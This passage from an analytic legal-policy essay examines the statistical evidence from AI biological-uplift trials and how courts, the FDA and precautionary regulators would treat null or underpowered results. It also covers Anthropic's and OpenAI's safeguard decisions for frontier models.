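Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. The biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 event. But coin tosses are independent, whereas a few unusually able people in the AI group could have raised its scores on every task. Marcus also noted that on one task, four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the score OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of 25 without it. This fourfold difference involves only five people. An exact one-tailed test gives a p-value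 of about 0.17, and the interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 33.

OpenAI also doubted significance testing, writing that a false negative could be much worse than a false positive when the purpose is early warning of a dangerous model. That is a good reason for a company to act on a non-significant result, but it does not make the result stronger evidence in a suit for damages.

A federal judge would probably admit both ways of analysing the OpenAI data. In Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works (2017), an age-discrimination case, an expert had found significant disparities in three of five overlapping groups of older workers. The Third Circuit held that Daubert did not require the expert to use a particular, conservative correction for multiple tests. Kaye and Stern advise judges to ask how an expert chose an analysis and what else the expert tried. For the OpenAI data, an honest answer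 would have to mention all 50 comparisons.

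## Can an underpowered null result establish that there is no uplift?

Because the plaintiff usually has the burden of proof, an AI company can win a lawsuit with a null result even if that result does not show its model is harmless. The judgment means only that this plaintiff failed to prove uplift, and other victims could still sue with better evidence. A developer that has to show its model is safe, however, needs evidence that uplift is absent or small.

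Kaye and Stern call a low-power null result "inconclusive rather than negative", but they add that a null result can be persuasive if the study had a good chance of detecting a meaningful effect. The two sides in a dispute over Active Site's trial would therefore argue about how likely the trial was to detect such an effect.

### How Active Site's trial lost its power

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. With those rates and a one-tailed test at the 5% level, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power. The researchers aimed for 160 people, to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153. That was enough for their plan, but far fewer people completed the core tasks than they had expected.

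The plan combined separate guesses about each task. For the control arm, the researchers assumed success rates of 53% for growing cells, 58.5% for assembling DNA and 42% for producing the virus. The first guess was close, but the other two were more than three times the actual rates.

After the trial, the researchers recalculated its power using the control arm's actual completion rate of 6.6%. They estimated about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to 12.3%) and about a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to 17.4%). These chances look too high, because the researchers used Fisher's exact test for the main result. That test is strict when successes are few, and it lowers the chances to about 25% and 60%.

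Suppose a judge initially thinks it equally likely that AI makes no difference and that it doubles the odds of success. A null result from such a trial has a probability of about 95% if AI makes no difference and, on the researchers' figure, 64% if it doubles the odds. A judge who learns only that the result was not significant should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the trial had kept its planned power of 90%, the judge should lower it to about 10%.

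However, whether a trial is underpowered depends on the size of the effect in question. If AI had raised the completion rate by the 21.6 percentage points in the plan, from 6.6% to 28.2%, this trial would have had a better than 95% chance of detecting the increase.

### How judges have treated small negative studies

In *Cooley v. Lincoln Electric Co* (2010), Judge O'Malley of a federal court in Ohio had to decide what a defence expert could tell the jury based on null results. Cooley, a welder, claimed that manganese in welding fumes had damaged his nervous system. The defence's toxicologist, Jeffrey Brent, had reviewed about 30 studies and concluded that none had found a link. The plaintiffs accepted that Brent could tell the jury there was no evidence that welders suffer more parkinsonism (symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease) than other people.

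Brent also wanted to testify that the actual risk was "infinitesimally small" and surely below 0.4%. O'Malley ruled that he had no basis for that opinion without some mathematical examination of the studies' power. She planned to question him without the jury present to settle what he could say, but the defence never called him.

Schachtman thinks O'Malley's concern was misguided. According to Schachtman Law's *Power in the Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence*, nearly all the studies had found risk ratios at, below or very close to 1, and Brent had looked at their confidence intervals. A 2012 meta-analysis of many studies then found that people who worked with welding fumes or manganese had a lower risk of Parkinson's disease than others. Schachtman's criticism is reasonable, because many consistent studies with narrow confidence intervals make a link unlikely. But he concedes that O'Malley's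 comments have some validity for a single study. A developer that relied on Active Site's trial alone would have only one study, which is weaker evidence.

The outcome of *Smith v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories Co* (2003) depended on a small subgroup in a study. Rita Smith last took the diet drugs known as fen-phen in April 1997. She first noticed shortness of breath almost three years later, and her doctors diagnosed a rare lung disease. The leading study had compared 95 patients with 335 other people and found that appetite suppressants multiplied the odds of the disease by 6.3. For people like Smith, who had stopped taking the drugs more than a year before their symptoms began, the odds ratio was 2.4 and not statistically significant.

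The manufacturer argued that this result showed the risk does not last. Voorhees, the federal judge in North Carolina who heard the motions, concluded that the study lacked the power to settle the question for people who had stopped earlier. The subgroup contained only seven patients, and a co-author testified that the study's main purpose had been to measure the overall link.

He also decided to instruct the jury to treat only the statistically significant findings as evidence of causation, so neither side could use the figure of 2.4 to show that the drug was or was not to blame. The instruction went too far, although treating both sides alike has some appeal. An estimate of 2.4 from seven patients is weak evidence that some risk remained, and a jury can give it a little weight.

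Neither judge said how much power a null result needs, or for what size of effect. Schachtman Law criticizes an earlier edition of the Reference Manual for the same omission. A curve can show a study's power for each size of effect, but judges also need to know which point on the curve matters in law.

### Why the interval is a better guide than power

Power is a tool for planning a trial, when researchers still have to guess the size of the effect. Afterwards they can estimate it from the data, so the textbook *Modern Epidemiology*, which Schachtman Law quotes, recommends estimating the effect directly and giving an interval.

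Two versions of the invented trial could each have 100 people per arm and ten successes in the control arm, with six people succeeding with AI in the first version and 18 in the second. Both results are null, and both trials had about 50% power to detect a doubling. But the interval for the risk ratio is 0.23 to 1.59 in the first version and 0.87 to 3.7 in the second, so the first result is hard to reconcile with a doubling, while the second fits one well. The power calculation can't be used to distinguish the two results because it is the same for both.

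Some analysts mistakenly calculate power for the effect the trial happened to observe. This "observed power" adds no information beyond the p-value. A two-tailed p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power. The invented trial's p-value of 0.21, for example, corresponds to 24%. A lawyer who attacks a null result for its low observed power therefore gives no reason to doubt it beyond the fact that it was null.

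Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake by using odds ratios of 2 and 3 instead of the observed odds ratio. However, they based the baseline rate of 6.6% on only five successes in the control arm. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 14%, so the power figures are also quite uncertain.

A null result from a high-powered trial can still favour a real effect over no effect, as the epidemiologist Sander Greenland pointed out in 2012. If a trial has 90% power to detect a certain effect in a two-tailed test, that effect must lie about 3.24 standard errors from zero. An observed effect 1.9 standard errors from zero just misses significance but is closer to 3.24 than to zero, so the data are about 2.5 times as probable if the effect is real as they are if there is none. Kaye and Stern's advice about high-power studies is sound for a judge who knows only that a result was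 null, but a judge who can see the estimate and its interval should use them. Kaye and Stern themselves suggest that intervals may be more valuable than tests.

### A doubling or a gain of 15 points?

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues conclude that the AI models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". Whether the data support that depends on how one measures a substantial increase. The interval for the risk ratio goes up to 2.62, so the trial leaves a doubling open. But the interval for the difference runs only from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. (The simple formula used for the invented trial gives −8.8 to +6.1, but the researchers' method suits small counts better.)

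A gain of 15 points is therefore well outside the interval. In the post for METR, one of the people who ran the trial gives 15 points as an example of the larger uplift that future trials might find. The forecasters' median predictions for the two arms also differed by 15 points. The interval also excludes a gain of 10 points, the minimum that Gupta and colleagues would count as material.

The table compares the two measures for all of Active Site's tasks, using the intervals that the researchers published.

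| Result | Risk ratio, 95% interval | Excludes a doubling? | Difference in points, 95% interval | Excludes a gain of 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks | 0.24 to 2.62 | No | −9.9 to +6.9 | Yes |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 0.89 to 1.25 | Yes | −8.6 to +16.9 | No |
| Growing cells | 0.97 to 1.62 | Yes | −1.8 to +28.1 | No |
| Assembling DNA | 0.42 to 1.69 | Yes | −14.9 to +9.2 | Yes |
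| Producing the virus | 0.72 to 3.29 | No | −5.2 to +17.8 | No |
| Measuring genetic material | 0.57 to 4.43 | No | −5.6 to +13.4 | Yes |

None of these six results is statistically significant, but they rule out different things. As in the invented trials, the interval is narrow for the difference and wide for the ratio when successes are rare, and the reverse is true when successes are common, as with growing cells. Successes on the core tasks were rare, so a developer could truthfully tell a court that the trial rules out a large difference in success rates, and a plaintiff could truthfully reply that it doesn't rule out a large ratio.

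The difference in success rates is useful because it translates into numbers of people. If 1,000 people like Active Site's participants attempted the core tasks, a gain of 6.9 percentage points would mean 69 more successes. But the participants worked in a stocked laboratory, and an attacker without one would probably have a much lower chance of success. If that chance were 0.1%, an AI that doubled it would add only 0.1 percentage points, so a margin of 10 or 15 points would be useless.

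If AI multiplies people's chances of success by a similar factor in the laboratory and in a real attack, a ratio would carry over from one to the other better than an absolute difference would. Nobody knows whether it does. A developer that wants to prove safety should therefore choose its measure before the trial starts, and its claim would be much stronger if it met a margin on both measures.

### Proving that uplift is small

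A trial can show that uplift is smaller than a stated margin, but not that it is exactly zero, because the interval around its estimate always has some width. To show this, statisticians reverse the usual null hypothesis. They assume that uplift is at least as large as the margin and test whether the data contradict that assumption. This is called a non-inferiority test when only one direction matters, as with harm, and an equivalence test when the effect must be small in both directions.

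If the whole interval lies below the margin, the trial has excluded an uplift of that size. A one-tailed test at the 5% level uses the upper limit of the 90% interval, because that interval leaves 5% above it. For Active Site's core tasks, that limit is about 2.16 by the normal approximation, so the trial narrowly fails to exclude a doubling. It came this close partly by luck, because the AI arm happened to do slightly worse than the control arm. If AI truly made no difference, a trial with so few successes would exclude a doubling only about 30% of the time.

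A civil court does not have to require statistical significance at the 5% level. On the pre-registered result, the probability that AI less than doubled the completion rate was about 93% with a flat prior and 78% with the forecasters' prior. If a developer had to prove that claim for these tasks and models by a preponderance of the evidence, even this underpowered trial might be enough. To satisfy a judge like O'Malley, the developer's expert would have to argue from the interval rather than just point to the lack of significance.

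Proving that AI gave no uplift at all is much harder, because the pre-registered result and the pooled model point in opposite directions.

How large would a trial have to be to exclude a doubling by the stricter scientific convention? If AI truly makes no difference and p is the success rate in both arms, the number of people needed per arm for 80% power in a one-tailed test at the 5% level is approximately:

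2 × (1 − p)/p × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (ln 2)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With Active Site's control rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 365 people per arm, or 730 in all, almost five times as many as took part. The next table gives the number per arm for other margins and success rates.

| Uplift to exclude (risk ratio) | 2% succeed | 6.6% succeed | 20% succeed |
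|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 145 | 40 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 365 | 105 |
| 1.5 | 3,690 | 1,065 | 300 |

These figures apply if AI has no effect. If the true risk ratio were 1.32, the pooled model's estimate for the core tasks, a trial would need about 880 people per arm to show that the ratio was below 2. A trial can need far fewer people if the margin is set in percentage points. At a success rate of 6.6%, about 76 people per arm, almost exactly the size of Active Site's trial, are enough to exclude a gain of 10 points.

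The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post for METR. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial of 730 people would cost about $9 million, but it would probably cost less because most of the costs are fixed. A leading AI company could easily afford that. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, to predict success rates better, or longer trials, to give people time to finish. More time could help a great deal, because if 20% of people succeeded, a trial would need only about 105 people per arm to exclude a doubling.

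### How the FDA has used margins

American drug regulators already require companies to prove that some differences are small. To sell a generic drug, a company normally has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original does. For both the total amount absorbed and the peak level, the FDA requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic to the original to lie entirely between 80% and 125%. A wide interval counts against the company, because the company has the burden of proof.

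The FDA used to rely on power instead. It accepted a generic if the difference from the original was not statistically significant and the study had 80% power to detect a difference of 20%. In 1987 Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the agency, showed that a very precise study could fail this test because it detected a trivial difference, while a less precise study that found the same difference could pass. The FDA adopted the interval rule in the early 1990s. Its experience is a good reason not to let an AI developer prove safety with a null result and a power calculation.

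Generic drug studies can be small, often with a few dozen volunteers, because each volunteer usually takes both versions of the drug and researchers measure blood levels instead of waiting for rare events. A laboratory uplift trial cannot easily use that design, because people who learned to grow cells with AI would keep that knowledge when they later tried without it.

The FDA's rules for diabetes drugs are a closer comparison, because they dealt with an uncommon harm. After a 2007 analysis linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks, the agency issued guidance in December 2008 for developers of new diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, was below 1.8. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another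 trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The best estimate also had to be reassuring, so a drug with an estimated ratio of 1.5 could fail even if its upper limit was below 1.8.

Excluding these margins took a lot of data. If a drug makes no difference, a trial needs about 122 cardiovascular events to exclude a ratio of 1.8 with 90% power, and about 611 to exclude 1.3. By comparison, Active Site's main outcome had nine successes. Drug companies ran trials with thousands of patients each, often for several years. The trials did not show that the new drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and some drugs, such as empagliflozin, reduced deaths from heart disease. In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement that recommends broader safety data but no longer sets a standard margin for every new drug.

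The agency dropped the margins after companies had repeatedly met them, so the episode does not show that the margins were unworkable. A two-step rule could also suit AI, with a loose margin for an initial release and a tighter one for keeping the model available. However, an AI company may replace its model several times before a trial ends, whereas a drug stays the same.

### How long does a null result last?

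The post for METR describes Active Site's result as a "mid-2025 snapshot" and reports that companies launched four frontier models during the trial. Claude Opus 4.1 became available to participants only on 18 August 2025, four days before the trial ended.

The reanalysis of the transcripts, published in November 2026 by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, suggests that the result is already out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the transcripts for the DNA task with participants' laboratory notebooks. They found that many failures that could have been mistaken for poor laboratory technique followed errors in planning. The 2026 models avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. The researchers conclude that a trial of newer models could find greater uplift.

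Active Site's trial excluded both a doubling and a gain of 15 points for only one task, assembling DNA. The trial's strongest evidence against large uplift is therefore for the task on which newer models have clearly improved.

But only another trial can show whether better advice would make people succeed more often. The control arm did barely better than the AI arm at assembling DNA, even though it received no wrong advice from a chatbot. Correcting the models' mistakes might therefore only bring people with AI up to the level they would have reached without it. The forecasters, who answered before the reanalysis came out, expected 7% of people using 2026 models to complete the core tasks.

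A null result goes out of date faster than a positive one. If a 2025 model helped beginners, a more capable 2026 model probably helps them too, unless its safeguards get in the way. But the 2026 model might help beginners even if the 2025 model did not.

The post for METR proposes running in-depth trials about every six months, and notes that adding another model is easy once the participants are in place. With 365 people per arm, two trials a year would need 1,460 participants. Researchers could instead combine several smaller trials in a meta-analysis. Kaye and Stern note that this can in principle give more power than any single study. They cite a 2007 decision in which a federal court admitted a meta-analysis of all available randomised trials of certain painkillers, published and unpublished. But a meta-analysis of successive AI models would estimate their average uplift, which could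 stay below the margin even if the newest model's uplift exceeded it.

A trial's age matters more in some lawsuits than in others. If someone carried out an attack with a model from mid-2025, Active Site's trial would be relevant even if the case reached court in 2030. The trial would be much less useful to a company defending the release of a new model, because the company would also need some evidence that the new model is no more helpful than the old ones. One inexpensive check would be to give the new model the questions that Active Site's participants asked and have experts compare its answers with the old ones. If the new answers were clearly better, the company could no longer rely on the old null result.

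## What changes under a precautionary standard?

A precautionary standard permits or requires protective action before anyone has shown that harm is more probable than not. The best-known statement of this standard is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of grave or permanent harm to the environment should not treat a lack of "full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective protection. The declaration does not specify how much evidence is enough for a regulator to act. *Precautionary principle court*, by Janssen and van Asselt, quotes the declaration's wording but notes that the principle has no single accepted definition.

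A rule about uplift could be precautionary in at least three ways. It could let an agency act on a probability below 50%, make the developer prove that a model is safe, or require safeguards whenever a trial's confidence interval includes a dangerous value. Active Site's result can lead to opposite decisions depending on which approach a legislature chooses.

### Acting on a probability below 50%

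An agency could still bear the burden of proof but need to show only a lower probability of danger. By the error-cost formula, if missing a danger is 19 times as bad as imposing a needless safeguard, the agency should act once the probability of danger passes 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Active Site's pre-registered result, combined with a flat prior, gives about a 7% chance that AI at least doubled a beginner's success rate, so the agency should act. That 7% would fall far short for a plaintiff who had to prove a doubling in a suit for damages.

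Small changes in the assumptions reverse the decision. If a missed danger is only nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10% and the trial falls short. The break-even ratio is about 13 to 1. Under the sceptical prior, the probability of a doubling is below 1%, which fails even at 19 to 1. Under the forecasters' firmer prior, it is 22%, which passes at 4 to 1.

The 19-to-1 ratio also needs justification, and the forecasters who predicted Active Site's results provide a rough check. Their median estimate of the risk of a catastrophic outbreak in 2028 was 0.2%, or 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. If such an outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, the extra half a percentage point would add about $5 billion a year in expected damage. For the 5% threshold to be right, a needless safeguard would have to cost about a nineteenth of that, or $260 million a year. A doubling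 would presumably add less risk than a fivefold uplift, so the safeguard would have to be cheaper still. Filters on a chatbot's answers about dangerous biology might be cheap enough, but keeping a leading model off the market almost certainly would not.

Winters (2013), in *False Certainty*, objects to courts that force regulators to produce such figures. Winters argues that quantified risk looks objective but comes from a messy, subjective process, and that demanding numbers can lead an agency to contradict a law that requires caution. The first point is true here, since the choice of prior moves the probability of a doubling from under 1% to 22%. But a regulator who gives no figures still makes the same choices, and nobody else can check them. An agency would do better to publish a range of priors and costs and explain which it relied on.

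### Making the developer prove safety

Moving the burden of proof changes who loses when the evidence is balanced or missing. Active Site's evidence on whether AI doubled the success rate is neither. The probability that AI less than doubled it is about 93% on a flat prior, so a developer who had to prove only that, by a preponderance of the evidence, would succeed. If the developer had to prove that AI gave no uplift at all, the outcome would depend on the analysis, because the probability of no uplift is about 65% on the pre-registered result but only 22% on the pooled model.

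Moving the burden of proof from the agency to the developer matters most for a new model that nobody has tested on people. The lack of a trial can then stop a release that would otherwise go ahead.

Legislatures often shift the burden of proof and also set a demanding standard, a combination that is much harder to meet. A developer who had to be 95% sure that AI did not double beginners' success would narrowly fail with Active Site's figure of 93%. The EU Code comes close to such a standard where it expects developers to rule out a risk "conclusively" before they use simpler safety methods.

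### Acting on the upper end of the interval

An agency could require safeguards unless a trial's whole confidence interval lies below a set margin, a test like the one the FDA used for diabetes drugs. Active Site's 95% interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62, so the developer would need safeguards if the margin were a risk ratio of 2. It would not need them if the margin were a difference of 10 percentage points, because the interval for the difference extends only to 6.9 points.

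On a flat prior, acting whenever the interval includes a doubling is equivalent to the low-probability rule. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% probability above its upper end, so an agency that uses one treats a missed danger as 39 times as bad as a needless safeguard. With a 90% interval, the probability is 5% and the ratio is 19.

But the interval rule ignores both the prior and the severity of the harm, and it usually becomes stricter as trials get smaller. The interval for the ten-person Los Alamos pilot reached a ratio of about 20. Taken literally, the rule would make that pilot look much more alarming than Active Site's trial, even though the pilot mostly shows that ten people are too few.

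The table applies the three approaches to Active Site's core tasks.

| Rule | What the trial gives | Are safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|
| Act if a doubling is at least 5% probable | About 7% on a flat prior, below 1% on the sceptical prior | Yes on the flat prior, no on the sceptical one |
| Developer must prove less than a doubling, by a preponderance | About 93% on a flat prior | No |
| Developer must prove no uplift, by a preponderance | About 65% on the pre-registered result, 22% on the pooled model | Depends on the analysis |
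| Act unless the 95% interval excludes a doubling | Upper end of 2.62 | Yes |
| Act unless the 95% interval excludes a gain of 10 points | Upper end of 6.9 points | No |

### Leaded gasoline: a significant risk is enough

The leading American authority for early action is the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate gasoline additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The EPA concluded that lead from car exhaust posed "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

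Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. The court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority held that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a small one. The reasoning behind the 19-to-1 calculation is similar, though the judges did not set a number.

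The majority would not let the EPA act on "hunches or wild guesses", but it accepted trends, projections from imperfect data and preliminary results that scientists could not yet certify as fact. An agency could place much of the uplift evidence in these categories, including the partial progress that Active Site's participants made with AI.

However, the court had particular reasons to be lenient. Lead was everywhere, so researchers could not find an unexposed comparison group, and they could not ethically expose volunteers to it deliberately. But uplift researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI on harmless tasks. An agency that relied on one wide confidence interval and never asked for a larger trial would have a weaker justification than the EPA had.

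The decision is also relevant to defining uplift. Ethyl argued that the EPA could regulate exhaust lead only if it was dangerous by itself. The D.C. Circuit let the EPA count it together with the lead that people already took in from food and paint, because children are harmed by the total amount. By the same reasoning, an agency might ask whether AI, the internet and ordinary laboratory suppliers together enable a beginner to make a weapon, even if AI's own contribution is modest. By contrast, California's SB 53 excludes information that is already public from its definition of catastrophic risk.

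The decision depended largely on the wording of the statute. A neighbouring section of the Clean Air Act applied to pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, and the majority read that phrase as requiring actual harm. A law covering AI models that "may" help an attacker would similarly require less evidence than one covering models that do help.

### Benzene: someone must find a risk first

Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court set a limit on precaution in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, though it had little evidence of harm at 10. Its policy was to assume that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless industry proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

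The Court struck down the new limit, though no single opinion had a majority. Four justices concluded that the statute required OSHA to find a "significant" risk before regulating, and that OSHA had exceeded its powers by making industry prove safety. In a footnote, however, they pointed to a pesticide law in which Congress had deliberately put that burden on manufacturers. A federal agency that wanted to put the same burden on AI developers would therefore need clear authority from Congress.

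Three of the four added that OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million posed a significant risk, though the risk itself could be far below 50%. They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a glass of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance. OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty" and could lean towards overprotection, as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

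Statistical significance would not have won OSHA's case. In the only study that suggested a leukaemia risk at low doses, Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers when it expected 0.2. The probability of three or more deaths by chance alone was about 0.001, but this did not establish what had caused them. Dow's researchers thought the three men had probably worked with other dangerous chemicals, and they found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure.

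An agency that had only Active Site's main result would struggle to justify a rule under the benzene ruling. The 7% chance of a doubling mostly reflects the uncertainty left by having only nine successes, and OSHA lost after treating a lack of proof of safety as a reason to regulate. The agency would need positive evidence, such as the gains on written tasks, the growing-cells result and the better advice that 2026 models give. It would also need some estimate of how many people might attempt an attack.

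The requirement delayed the stricter limit by about a decade but did not prevent it. In 1987 OSHA brought back the limit of 1 part per million, this time with an estimate that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. Supporters of the requirement can argue that OSHA was able to produce the evidence once a court insisted on it, while critics can point to the delay.

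### Pfizer: no purely hypothetical risks

European courts accept precaution more readily. In 1998 the EU's Council, which represents national governments, withdrew permission for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that Pfizer sold as an animal feed additive. The Council feared that resistant bacteria would spread from livestock to people. Pfizer sued, but the court now called the General Court rejected all its claims in September 2002, according to a case summary by the UN's environment programme (UNEP 2002).

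The court held that governments can act without "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real, as the article *Precautionary principle* explains. But they cannot act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", and first need a scientific assessment of how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. The EU's expert committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk. The court let the Council reject that advice because the Council had given scientific reasons of comparable quality, including a new study on rats.

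Active Site's trial would probably count as part of such an assessment, since it supports a rough probability for each size of uplift. A regulator who merely imagined what a future model might do would fail the test. A regulator with good evidence that models are improving, but no trial of the newest one, falls between these cases. *Pfizer* suggests that this evidence could be enough if the regulator explained the inference, but the benzene ruling makes it doubtful that an American agency could rely on it without a statute that clearly allowed it.

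### How Anthropic and OpenAI decided

AI companies have already made precautionary decisions about biology, with no court or agency involved. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for its earlier models.

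The evidence included an uplift trial in which groups of only eight to ten people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated in advance that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant extra risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The estimated ratio for Opus 4 was below both thresholds.

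But the trial was too small to show that the true ratio was below 2.8. Anthropic gave a margin of plus or minus 13 points on each average and no interval for the ratio. The ratio's interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 4.4 if those margins are 95% confidence intervals, and from roughly 0.8 to 7.6 if they are standard errors. Both upper ends are well above 2.8. Anthropic said the result was close enough to its limit that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and this reasoning is very similar to acting on the upper end of an interval.

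The company did not apply that reasoning mechanically. In the same trial, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.7 times the control group's average, and Anthropic released that model under its weaker ASL-2 safeguards. On the first reading of the margins, the interval for Sonnet 4 reached about 3, so a strict rule would have covered it too. Anthropic apparently gave more weight to its results from other tests than to the upper end of a very wide interval.

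Two months later, in July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks by itself. It classified the model as having "High" biological capability, which its Preparedness Framework defines as giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition and was taking "a precautionary approach". OpenAI based the decision mainly on tests of the model rather than on a trial with novices.

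Active Site's trial was under way that summer and ended with a null result. This does not show that either company was wrong, because the trial did not rule out a doubling on its main outcome. It also did not test the safeguards, since participants used models without safety classifiers. The result does suggest that the danger in mid-2025 was smaller than many people had feared. A company that needed a significant laboratory result before acting would have left its filters off.

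The wording had changed by 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 still treats the model as High, a phrase that lets the company apply safeguards without asserting that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI also does not require every test to point the same way. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44% on a test of fixing laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54%.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview separates help with known weapons from help with new and potentially far more destructive ones. Anthropic kept its safeguards for known weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold for new weapons, citing weaknesses in its open-ended scientific reasoning and judgement. The evidence was also stronger than in 2025. In a written trial with 33 participants, PhD biologists scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically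 significant difference. Anthropic no longer needs a precautionary argument for that kind of help, but it still needs one for physical laboratory work and for threats too new for anyone to have run a good trial.

### A burden that nobody can meet

Critics of precaution can point out that a small trial will almost never satisfy a rule that demands proof of safety. The U.S. Supreme Court likewise objected that OSHA's policy gave industry the "concededly impossible" task of proving that some level of benzene is safe. A trial the size of Active Site's would usually fail to exclude a doubling even if AI made no difference. According to the post for METR, companies also typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks.

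This is a strong argument against banning every model that lacks such proof, but a weaker one against graded safeguards, which depend on how much the evidence shows. A developer that could not exclude a doubling might have to filter dangerous questions and monitor for misuse. A developer whose trial found a large uplift might have to limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users, or hold the model back. In *Ethyl* the EPA reduced lead in stages, and the D.C. Circuit counted this in its favour. The court compared the case with one from 1975 in which a mining company was dumping possibly carcinogenic waste into Lake Superior. The judges in that case had only an unproved medical theory of harm, and they gave the company a reasonable time to stop.

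In the benzene ruling, the justices suggested another way to handle thin evidence. OSHA could set a limit it could justify and still require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to levels below it. The results would show whether the limit was right. For AI, a regulator could allow a release with moderate safeguards and require the company to report attempted misuse and test the model further.

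Review dates would stop a temporary precaution from becoming permanent by default. The METR post proposes a trial every six months, which would give each review new results to consider. Since 2002, EU food law has required regulators to review precautionary measures within a reasonable time. A review can also lead to tighter rules. In 2006, long after it banned virginiamycin, the EU prohibited all antibiotics used to make livestock grow faster.

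Review works only if someone can act on its findings. METR's six-month proposal therefore covers only releases that are meaningfully reversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial. It can't do so once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone who downloaded them can keep a copy and cheaply remove the safeguards. The case for demanding evidence before release is therefore much stronger for open-weight models.

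### What safeguards cost researchers

Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon also helps people develop vaccines and treatments, so a filter that blocks attackers will also block some legitimate researchers. Suppose 100,000 biologists and ten would-be attackers use a chatbot whose filter stops nine of the attackers and wrongly refuses 1% of the biologists, or 1,000 people. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what those nine attackers could have done with the answers, which uplift trials are supposed to help determine.

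The measured effect on ordinary users appears to be small. When Anthropic tested an early version of its filters in early 2025, they raised refusals on everyday traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%. But an average over all users doesn't show the burden on the few who ask about dangerous biology for their work. Both companies have a way to exempt vetted researchers, which helps people at large institutions more than it helps a student or a small laboratory abroad.

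The METR post also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Filters take months to develop, and early use lets a company find and fix cases where they block harmless questions. This supports precaution at the development stage even for someone who doubts that today's models are dangerous, but it does not justify leaving a badly tuned filter in place for years.

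### Weak trials and missing trials

A developer's incentives depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. If an agency must prove uplift, a company can gain from running a trial that is too small to detect it, because the result will probably be null and the company can quote it. Running no trial costs even less. Some companies have published very little. Meta's 2025 documentation for Llama 4 mentions a test of uplift among novices but gives no figures, and a 2026 review of the published evidence found no information from DeepSeek about its testing for biological threats. Both companies release open-weight models, for which safeguards added after release are least useful.

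If safeguards depend on the upper end of the interval, an underpowered trial hurts the company that ran it. A larger trial narrows the interval and, if uplift really is small, gives the company a better chance of avoiding restrictions. A company could still game the rule by choosing a task so hard that almost everyone fails, which makes the interval in percentage points look reassuring, or by running several trials and publishing only the most favorable one. A regulator could prevent most of this by approving the task, the margin and the number of participants in advance, and by requiring the company to publish every trial it starts.

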